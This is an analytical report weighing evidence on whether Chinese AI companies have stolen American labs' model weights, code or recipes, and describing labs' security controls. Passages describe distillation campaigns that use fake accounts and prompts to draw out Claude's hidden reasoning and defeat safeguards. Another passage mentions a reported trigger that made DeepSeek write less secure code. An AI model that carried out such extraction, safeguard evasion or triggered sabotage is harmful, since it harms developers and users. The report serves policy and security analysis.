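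The agencies' summary and their account of the companies describe no break-in at an American lab and no insider. The techniques that SecureWorld lists from the advisory are all ways of using a model from outside, such as fake accounts, resellers, shared subscriptions and prompts that draw out hidden reasoning. This omission is only slight evidence that no spying took place, because the FBI and NSA would be unlikely to reveal an open espionage case in a public notice about distillation.

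The law is unsettled on whether distillation can count as theft of a trade secret. American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret but allows reverse engineering, and a distiller who uses false accounts arguably does both. Claude's ordinary answers are hardly secret, because Anthropic sells them to the public. Its hidden chain of thought is closer to a secret, because Anthropic takes steps to keep it from customers. Some resellers also use stolen credit cards and passwords, which is a crime whether or not distillation is theft. Even if a court ruled that distillation is theft, that would not mean the companies had read anything on a lab's internal systems.

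### Who might have the originals anyway?

The companies' eagerness for Claude's answers suggests that they lack anything better, but it is weak evidence about what the Chinese state has. If the Ministry of State Security had a lab's files and kept them to itself, Chinese companies would still distill as they do now. China would then be on the fourth rung of the ladder of claims, one short of full access.

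One company might also have secrets that its rivals lack. Anthropic and the agencies together name eight distillers, but not ByteDance or Tencent, two of China's largest AI developers. If the ministry had given a stolen model to only one trusted company, we could not tell from the behaviour of the eight. A company that distils one lab's model could also have another lab's files. This matters less for DeepSeek, which the agencies accuse of distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

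### Would a company with the weights still distill?

A company with Claude's weights would still want Claude's answers to train its own models. Anthropic notes that frontier labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, although they have the weights of both. But the company could generate the answers itself, including the whole chain of thought. It would also see the probability of every possible next token, not just the one in the answer. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used such probabilities when they popularised distillation in 2015, because they give the student model more to learn from. The company wouldn't need an account with any lab, so no lab could ban it or secretly give it worse answers, which the agencies now recommend doing to suspected distillers.

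Buying answers might still be cheaper than running a stolen model. Resellers offer American models at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory. If each of Alibaba's 151 million answers ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second per eight-chip server, Alibaba would need about 38 servers running for three months, which would cost about $1.7 million at $2.50 per chip per hour. Buying the same answers would cost about $7.5 million at $25 per million tokens, roughly Anthropic's list price for its Opus models, or $1.5 million from a reseller that charged a fifth of that. The 151 million figure comes from Anthropic, but the answer length, server speed, chip price and reseller discount are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the cost of reading the questions. Either option could therefore be cheaper,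 and a company short of chips might prefer to buy.

Cost doesn't explain the effort to get at hidden reasoning, though. A company with the weights could have read the reasoning on its own machines, without trying twelve thousand tricks or turning coded references back into text. DeepSeek and Moonshot could also have answered their customers with the stolen model, instead of sending confidential requests to a competitor.

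A lab that had stolen Claude might still distill it to hide the theft, but a cover story wouldn't need 151 million exchanges, or several companies working hard to defeat the same protections. If its model began to resemble Claude, the lab could attribute the resemblance to distillation, which risks little more than banned accounts. The lab might also distill because running the stolen model would reveal the theft to many engineers.

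The campaigns are therefore good evidence that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu did not have usable, current weights for the Claude Opus models they targeted. They don't rule out theft of an older model, because a company that had stolen one would still want its successor's outputs. They also don't show whether any of these companies stole the weights for Claude Mythos, which has restricted access. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill Mythos, but a company that couldn't query it could hardly try, whether or not it had stolen the weights.

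### Would a company with the code and documents still distill?

A Chinese company with an American lab's code and documents would almost certainly still distill the lab's models, because code and documents don't supply a model's outputs. A training recipe may call for a million worked solutions by a strong model, and a company that has read the recipe still has to get those solutions from somewhere. It might distill more effectively, since it would know which skills the American lab had found worth training. The fact that Chinese companies distill is therefore very weak evidence that they lack research notes or source code.

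Someone who could read Anthropic's current code and staff messages would know how Anthropic detected suspicious accounts, which ones it was about to ban and which ways of evading detection still worked. The Chinese labs don't seem to have known. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns. MiniMax carried on while Anthropic was watching its campaign. Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, and Alibaba had to move its traffic to another group. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best widely available model, and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results.

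Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its own reinforcement-learning environments (the practice tasks a model trains on) and for research on model architecture. If Alibaba had been able to copy Anthropic's environments, it would have needed less of that help, although its engineers might still have wanted an AI assistant to adapt the code.

The campaigns could have been clumsy even if Anthropic's secrets had been stolen. Accounts are cheap, so a company may not mind losing thousands of them, and Alibaba had replacements ready. A spy service with a source inside Anthropic might also prefer that the companies keep making mistakes, because a sudden improvement could expose the source. But if the service withheld its warnings, the companies did not have full access. The campaigns are therefore moderate evidence that the companies could not read Anthropic's current security code and staff messages,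 but almost no evidence about whether they had stolen some of its research documents.

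## Do Chinese models look as if their makers had American secrets?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If Chinese companies could read everything inside the American labs, their models ought to be about as good as the American ones and come out at about the same time.

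### How large is the gap now?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, then finds when an American model first matched a given Chinese model's score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score eight months earlier, at the end of March. The method is rough, because DeepSeek's score could be off by about three points either way. Epoch found that the best models' scores had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so three points equal two or three months of progress.

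The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. Since January, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese with American, but the leading open models are now Chinese. The average difference in score was eight points, which at 14 points a year would be seven months rather than four. Either the frontier has been rising faster this year or the two calculations measure time differently.

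The choice of method matters because companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a Chinese model with the next higher-scoring American model underestimates the gap, while comparing it with the next lower-scoring one overestimates it, and so prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and measure the distance between them.

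Government testers get similar results. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also described a widening gap, but The Decoder pointed out that independent measurements showed it holding roughly constant. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that, on a set of 70 tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older.

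The newest measurement is from December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares how well the two models break into three simulated computer networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the gap is about four months. Neither model got through the hardest network.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, is the main reason some people think China has already caught up. It beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*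 (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. According to The Decoder, this fits the allegation that Moonshot distilled Claude. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits theft of the weights less well, since a copy of an American model would hack as well as the original unless someone had weakened it.

Percentages and rankings can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Chinese models were 6% behind on leading benchmarks in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and about 3% behind by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. But gaining a few per cent near the top of a test may take many months. Rankings also change with each release. On 26 October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points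 behind the best American model on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. By 4 December, it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), because American labs had released new models in those six weeks.

Four months is a reasonable estimate of the gap for late 2026, give or take two or three. The estimate covers only models that the testers could use. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, and someone with full access would have those too.

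### How much computing power do Chinese labs have?

Analysts usually count AI computing power in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed divided by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the power of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch put that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

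The difference in chip production is even greater. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its AI chips in 2026 as Huawei, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. That makes Nvidia's output of computing power about 200 times Huawei's. The ratio should fall to about 100 by 2028.

Chinese AI companies also use Nvidia chips, however, so they are less than 200 times worse off than American ones. They bought some before export controls tightened and can rent others abroad, and Lohn told Congress's China commission that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth. According to Epoch AI, they prefer Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones is buggy and poorly documented. Training on Chinese chips is still possible. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*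 examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them.

Epoch's estimates for single training runs are older. Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out in November 2025. OpenAI used about 16 times as many for GPT-5, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking came within months of the frontier with far less computing, but OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss-120b, also did well with an amount similar to Kimi's. It scored 139.6 on Epoch's index in August 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 three months later, a lead too small to make theft the natural explanation.

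Chinese lab leaders have said they are behind, and they usually blame a shortage of chips. In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also described a shortage of know-how. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that less efficient use of data doubled this again, to four times as much. A company with American training recipes would not have had such a large disadvantage, or at least not for long.

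More recent remarks are vaguer. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that January that a Chinese company had no more than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening. But Moonshot claimed in July that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). These remarks are not strong evidence about theft, because a company with stolen secrets would have good reason to sound modest, and one without them might well boast to attract investors.

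### What would stolen weights or a stolen recipe do to the gap?

Engineers who had stolen a model's weights would need days or weeks to get it running on their own chips, and perhaps a little longer to change its name and typical behavior. If they had stolen only the training recipe, they would still have to train the model.

Suppose an American lab trains a model for three months, tests it for two and then releases it. If a Chinese company copied the weights on the day training ended and spent a month adapting the model, it could release its version a month before the American lab did.

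Now suppose the company copies the recipe instead, on the day training starts, and has one-fifth of the computing power. The training time is

training time = (3 months × 5) ÷ efficiency gain

where an efficiency gain of 2 means that the company needs only half as much computing to reach the same result. It might achieve this with a better method or by training partly on another model's answers. Allowing a month before the run to adapt the code and a month afterwards for testing gives these delays:

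| What the company copied | Efficiency gain | Training time | Release compared with the American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not needed | None | 1 month earlier |
| Recipe | None | 15 months | 12 months later |
| Recipe | Twofold | 7.5 months | 4.5 months later |
| Recipe | Threefold | 5 months | 2 months later |

All these numbers are invented for illustration, but the contrast between weights and recipes doesn't depend much on them. A company that regularly released disguised copies of the latest American models would keep up with the frontier or get ahead of it. Chinese companies have stayed several months behind for years, which is good evidence that none of them does this.

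The argument gets weaker as the gap shrinks. A company might avoid suspicion by waiting four months to release a stolen model, or it might steal weights only now and then. The gap also provides no evidence about a model that an intelligence service runs for its own use.

The gap does little to show whether companies have stolen recipes. With a stolen recipe and a twofold efficiency gain, the company in the example would be four and a half months behind, close to the real gap. But a company that had stolen nothing could also be four or five months behind if its researchers were good and kept up with published work.

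### Lawful reasons for the likeness

Some of what Chinese companies know comes from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from America. They list smuggled chips, distillation and "espionage/returnees" among the American sources. The last item groups spies with researchers who return to China, most of whom break no law.

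Much of the know-how is public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all chatbots, in 2017, and Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models. Even an announcement without details can help competitors. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, the company showed that results improved as the model spent more time on reinforcement learning and on thinking before it answered. OpenAI didn't explain how to do the training, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and was worth a large budget. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

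Chinese companies also learn from each other. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design very close to the one DeepSeek had published for V3. Such sharing means several Chinese labs can improve at once without each spying on American labs. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models.

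Chinese labs also gain know-how from people who studied or worked at American institutions. Yang Zhilin, a founder of Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote well-known papers with Google researchers. Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google before moving to ByteDance in 2025 to lead AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI the same year and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Such people may lawfully use their general skills but not their former employer's secrets. That line is hard to draw in practice, because researchers can't forget which experiments failed at their old lab.

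Lohn says that China has "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to come to China, through recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program and through Operation Fox Hunt. Fox Hunt mainly pursues fugitives, so it is weak evidence that China has forced many AI researchers to return. Lohn adds that American policies have driven some researchers away from the United States. Fewer AI researchers now move there, according to The Next Web's (2026) account of Stanford University's yearly AI report.

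DeepSeek depends less on researchers who have returned from abroad than one might expect. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

### Did DeepSeek and Moonshot invent anything?

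Chinese labs have published methods that no American lab is known to have used first. One is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek published in May 2024. While a chatbot writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in memory, and in a long conversation this record becomes very large. DeepSeek trained its model to store and use a compressed version, which made the record 93% smaller than in its previous model. Google researchers had published other ways to shrink the record as early as 2019, so the problem was already known, but DeepSeek's solution seems to have been new.

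DeepSeek described another method, group relative policy optimization, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. It simplifies a reinforcement-learning method that OpenAI had published in 2017. In OpenAI's version, a second model estimates how good an answer is likely to be, and training favours answers that do better than the estimate. DeepSeek removed the second model, which takes up a lot of memory. Its method has the main model write several answers to the same question and compares them:

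advantage of an answer = (its score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely. OpenAI has never published how it trained o1, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI already had a similar method. The date does show that DeepSeek was working on this kind of training before o1 gave other labs a reason to try it.

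Moonshot's best-known contribution builds on Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training that the American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators published in late 2024. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computing as the standard method. In very large runs, however, some values inside the model grew uncontrollably. Moonshot added a rule that scales down the weights responsible whenever those values pass a limit, and then trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a breakdown. Jordan joined OpenAI, which may have solved the same problem in its own way without disclosing how.

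These papers include experiments that other researchers have repeated and built on. Companies that can do such work don't need stolen methods to stay within a few months of American labs. A company could still present a stolen idea as its own, and because American labs publish so little, nobody outside them could easily detect the theft.

### Can a test show where a model came from?

Investigators can compare two models' weights, the tables they use to split words, or their answers. Comparing weights is the most reliable because training starts from random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive further training. Two models that started separately share no such traces. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford used this to test all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair.

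A word-splitting table lists the fragments, often more than 100,000, into which a model divides text. If two companies build their tables separately, the tables will share common words but differ in thousands of rare fragments. Identical tables are therefore a sign of copying, though not necessarily of theft. Alibaba disclosed that it based the table for its first Qwen models on one that OpenAI had published.

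Answers are the easiest to compare because the tester only needs to be able to use both models. In 2025 Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena gave pairs of models the beginnings of texts and tested whether they chose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs that the test flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of all the related pairs. The largest models had four billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Kimi K3, so the error rates might be quite different for frontier models.

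These tests work poorly for outsiders when the suspected original is secret. A university can't compare Kimi's weights with Claude's because it has only Kimi's. It can compare their answers, but distillation also produces similar answers, without any theft of weights. Chinese models' answers have sometimes identified the model as ChatGPT or Claude, but this proves little because the web contains a lot of text written by those chatbots. If the original is an unreleased model, outsiders can't compare the answers either.

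An American lab is in a better position, because it has its own weights and can download those of any open Chinese model. Anthropic could compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with every model it has trained. Reordering the parts of a stolen network can make the comparison harder, but researchers have developed tests that allow for that. Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba of distillation in great detail, but has never announced that the weights of one of their models matched its own. It would have little reason to hide a match, so this is fairly good evidence that these companies' open models are not copies of Claude. This evidence doesn't cover closed Chinese models, whose weights Anthropic can't download.

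Tests of this kind cannot detect a stolen recipe. A company that follows an American recipe starts training from its own random numbers, so its weights will look unrelated to the American model's. If it uses its own data, its word-splitting table and answers may look unrelated too. Investigators would need other evidence, such as an unusual setting or programming mistake that appears in both the company's code and the American lab's private code.

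### Would China want to use a stolen model?

Lohn argues that China's incentives to steal American AI are mixed. He thinks American companies want the most capable model at almost any cost, while Chinese companies want the most users and so give away models that are good enough and cheap to run. This lets them undercut the American companies without needing the best model.

The Chinese government also worries about what a foreign model may contain. Developers can train a model to reflect their own view of the world, or to behave differently when given a particular trigger. Lohn cites a CrowdStrike report that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told that it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Chinese officials could reasonably fear something similar in an American model. A company that stole the weights could not be sure of finding a hidden trigger, and might then run the model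 inside Chinese banks and ministries.

This is another possible reason why no stolen American model has turned up in a Chinese product, so the absence of one is somewhat weaker evidence that China has been unable to steal one. But the companies don't seem to share the government's caution, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. The worry about hidden behaviour also applies much less to training recipes, because engineers can read stolen code and research notes, test the ideas on a small model and keep only what works.

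## How do labs limit what one spy or intruder can take?

How much a spy at a frontier lab can read depends mainly on how the lab restricts access to its files. One spy could supply most of the lab's internal code, messages and documents if every employee can open everything, but far less if each employee can open only a twentieth of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their access rules since 2024, but several of the best-known details come from anonymous sources.

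### Access by need and separate projects

The most basic measure is to let each login open only the files its owner needs for work, which security engineers call least privilege. This limits a spy on the staff and an outsider with a stolen password equally, because either can open only what that account can. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists least privilege among the company's controls. AI Safety Level 3 is a set of safeguards that Anthropic adopted that May because it could not rule out that its new model would help people make biological or similar weapons.

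Employees' permissions tend to grow over time. An engineer who has to wait for access to a folder may lose a morning's work, so administrators have a reason to grant broad permissions, and people often keep their old ones when they change teams. In June 2024, OpenAI described a system called AccessManager that is meant to limit this. It gives researchers access for a limited time, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. When someone asks for a file, GPT-4 suggests a narrow set of permissions and a person checks the suggestion. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says the aim is to rely less on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles", which suggests that the company had some roles like that.

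Least privilege does little to restrain the administrators who assign permissions. It is also harder to enforce at the cloud providers that rent labs much of their computing, because the providers' own staff maintain the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams had to cover any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires its partners to apply equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but it can't watch a partner's staff as closely as its own.

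A lab can go further and close off whole projects. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI did this through "information tenting", which let employees open only the projects they were cleared for. People working on the reasoning model o1, then code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who were also cleared, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The Financial Times's sources were unnamed people close to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

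If tenting works as those people described, a spy on the billing team learns nothing about the next reasoning model. A spy inside the tent still learns a great deal, as does anyone who belongs to many tents, such as a research director or an engineer who maintains the shared training software. Friends also talk about work over lunch, and the rest of the staff will probably see much of the work once the company merges it into the main code.

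OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which tents don't prevent.

### A second person's approval

Both companies further restrict access to model weights. Under Anthropic's ASL-3 rules, an employee who needs the weights has to sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. A thief with one employee's password or a spy with no plausible reason to ask for the weights therefore can't easily reach them.

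A spy with a plausible reason to request the weights might well get approval. The approver can judge only whether the request makes sense for the job, and someone who adapts models to new chips may need the weights every week. An approver who sees dozens of similar requests will probably stop reading them closely. Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 standard protects against "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. The standard also doesn't cover insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced.

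OpenAI wrote in 2024 that several people had to approve access to unreleased weights, and repeated this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it had published by May 2026. Neither company describes a similar rule for research notes or staff messages. Researchers open these documents throughout the day, and needing a colleague's approval each time would make it very hard to work.

Anthropic also requires extra reviews before anyone changes certain sensitive code. These reviews make it harder for an insider to plant a back door, but they don't stop someone from reading the code.

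### Outbound data limits

An outbound data limit is a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network. It works on the assumption that a thief may already be inside. The time the thief needs is

time = size of the file ÷ maximum outbound rate

With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, a weights file of 1 terabyte (a million megabytes) takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Smaller things leave much faster:

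| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| A year of staff messages | 12.5 gigabytes | 3.5 hours |
| A code repository | 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes |
| Two thousand pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 6 seconds |
| A research document | 50 kilobytes | 0.05 seconds |

The sizes are round figures for illustration. The size of the staff messages is calculated by assuming that 5,000 employees each write 50 messages of 200 characters a day for 250 working days. Two thousand pages is roughly what Linwei Ding took from Google.

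Eleven days gives a security team time to notice a steady stream of data and cut it off. A thief could avoid setting off an alarm by sending only 10 kilobytes a second, but the weights would then take more than three years to send, and the lab would have replaced the model long before that. At the same rate, the whole code repository would take 28 hours.

The cap has weaknesses even for weights. A thief can round the numbers in the file to fewer digits, which might halve its size with some loss of quality. If ten servers each have their own allowance, the thief can use all ten and finish in little more than a day. The thief can also bypass the network by copying the file to a portable drive, so the lab has to control who can plug a drive into the machines.

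A low cap is also difficult because the computers that answer customers need the weights and have to send answers out. At about four characters per token, 1 megabyte a second carries roughly 250,000 tokens a second, far less than a popular chatbot produces in total. The lab therefore has to raise the cap or split the service into many parts, each with its own limit.

Anthropic called its outbound limits "preliminary" in May 2025. It hoped "over time" to lower them enough to make it very hard for a thief to remove the weights before anyone noticed, so they were evidently not that low yet. The company also found the work useful because it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. It wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

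OpenAI said in 2024 that it restricted outbound traffic around unreleased weights, but it didn't give a rate. In 2025, sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection. OpenAI has since confirmed that it runs models in isolated environments with outbound connections restricted by default, which is a narrower claim.

These limits protect weights far better than code, documents or messages, and they give no protection against someone who leaves with an idea he remembers. A Chinese company that wanted an American lab's training recipe would mostly need files near the bottom of the table.

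### Logs and alerts

Logs record who opened which file and when, and automatic alerts flag unusual activity. Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, where software analyses them, and also sets traps called honeypots. A honeypot might be a folder with a tempting name that nobody needs for work, so anyone who opens it is worth investigating. Honeypots work best against intruders who are exploring an unfamiliar network. An insider who already knows where the valuable files are can avoid them.

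A log also helps only if someone checks it. Google had records of Ding's copying for over a year before it searched them. A spy who reads only what the job requires leaves records that look normal, and so does an intruder who signs in with an employee's password during that employee's working hours.

OpenAI's security staff reportedly have a stronger tool for tracing leaks. When a news article reveals internal information, they feed the text into a special version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It finds the files or channels that contained the information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes this to The Information, which cited one anonymous source, and says nobody knows whether the tool has caught anyone. The tool would be much less useful against a foreign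 intelligence service, which doesn't publish what it steals, because investigators would have no article to start from.

### Staff vetting and checks on applicants

Vetting is meant to keep spies from getting a login. In-person interviews and careful checks of identity documents should stop most applicants who use false identities, like those Anthropic reported before its listing. These checks won't stop a qualified engineer who applies under his own name, has a clean record and agrees to help an intelligence service two years later.

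For that reason, labs also watch for problems among people they have already hired. OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors its systems for unusual activity. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting and monitors insider risk. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends insider-threat detection programmes as a basic practice.

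*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and that OpenAI has hired 22 in 2026, up from nine. Reuters compiled these figures from the data company Revelio Labs, not from the AI labs themselves. The growth suggests that the companies take the threat seriously, but it isn't evidence that they have found any spies, because a worried company would hire investigators even if it hadn't caught anyone.

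Senior people are the hardest to vet, because they have the widest access and can overrule the security staff. A foreign intelligence service may try to reach them through a romantic relationship. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that such approaches rarely begin with a request for secrets. They may start with a business introduction or a drink at a conference, and an executive who has become attached may refuse to listen by the time anyone raises concerns.

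### Closed rooms and buildings

Besides copying files, a spy in an office can overhear conversations, read whiteboards and look at unlocked screens. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had walled off some areas as "tented spaces", installed turnstiles and separated its private meeting rooms from those that visitors use. It also reported that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. In both cases the newspaper relied on a person familiar with the company's plans. Anthropic has described layers of security inside its offices, with monitoring and rules for guests.

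OpenAI has also introduced biometric entry, according to the earlier Financial Times report. A biometric reader checks a physical trait, such as a fingerprint, that an employee can't lend to someone else. Such a reader would have prevented the borrowed badge scans in the Ding case.

Closed rooms don't prevent remote access, and they work only if entry is well controlled. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room entered it without authorization.

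### What each lab has disclosed

Google DeepMind and xAI have published less about their daily practice. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first issued in May 2024, sets out levels of protection for model weights, with higher levels for more dangerous models. At one level, people outside the core research team could no longer access the raw weights on their own. The framework is mostly a plan for future models, so outsiders can't learn from it which controls are in force. In August 2025, xAI stated that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing from stealing critical information about its models, but it gave few details. In the same month, it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li over the alleged theft of files about Grok.

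| Lab | Measures | Date of the account | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval by two people for weights, early outbound limits, honeypots, access by need | May 2025 | The company |
| Anthropic | Strict vetting, monitoring of insider risk | November 2026 | The company, to the Financial Times |
| OpenAI | Time-limited access, approval by several people and outbound restrictions for weights | June 2024, mostly repeated by May 2026 | The company |
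| OpenAI | Separate projects, systems offline by default, biometric entry | July 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| OpenAI | Fewer permanent permissions, stronger separation of networks | August 2026 | The company |
| OpenAI | Closed office areas and turnstiles | November 2026 | Anonymous source |
| Meta | A building closed to other staff | November 2026 | Anonymous source |
| Google DeepMind | Planned levels of protection for weights | From May 2024 | The company |
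| xAI | A general assurance about thieves without state backing | August 2025 | The company |

The companies' own accounts are more reliable about which rules exist than about how well people follow them. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some employees or systems could still get around the rules then. The anonymous accounts describe life inside the offices more vividly, but outsiders can't check them, and people close to a company may want it to look well guarded.

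### What secrecy costs

Researchers have good reasons to dislike tents. Without them, a team can read about another team's failed experiments instead of repeating them, and an engineer can search old messages to see whether anyone has had the same strange error. In *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, Palazzolo wrote that Slack is "the glue that holds OpenAI together", citing former employees who said that everyone at the company, which then had 3,000 people, constantly used it to discuss their work. If most of those discussions are in channels that any employee can join, a single spy on the staff can read them.

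OpenAI reported in August 2026 that tighter security in its research systems had slowed its work. It had made the changes after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company separated risky work from the internet and other internal networks, reduced permanent permissions and worked on collecting better security logs. Meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many Astra experiments were still on hold while engineers moved them to the new systems. Monitoring the models' activity took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself.

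OpenAI designed these controls mainly to contain its own models, so the delays they cause don't directly measure how much keeping out spies would slow a lab down. But several of the controls would also hamper a human intruder. For example, a network is harder for anyone to explore when one compromised program can't reach the next. The delays also help explain why a lab in a close race might leave its research documents open to most of its staff, even if its security team would prefer to restrict them.

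### What AI agents can read

Labs increasingly let AI agents search company data on an employee's behalf. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes one that works across the company's data platform and answers questions in Slack, in coding tools and in the internal version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Put data to work*, nearly all of the product team now analyses company data with such agents, and the company sets access rules and safeguards for sensitive data.

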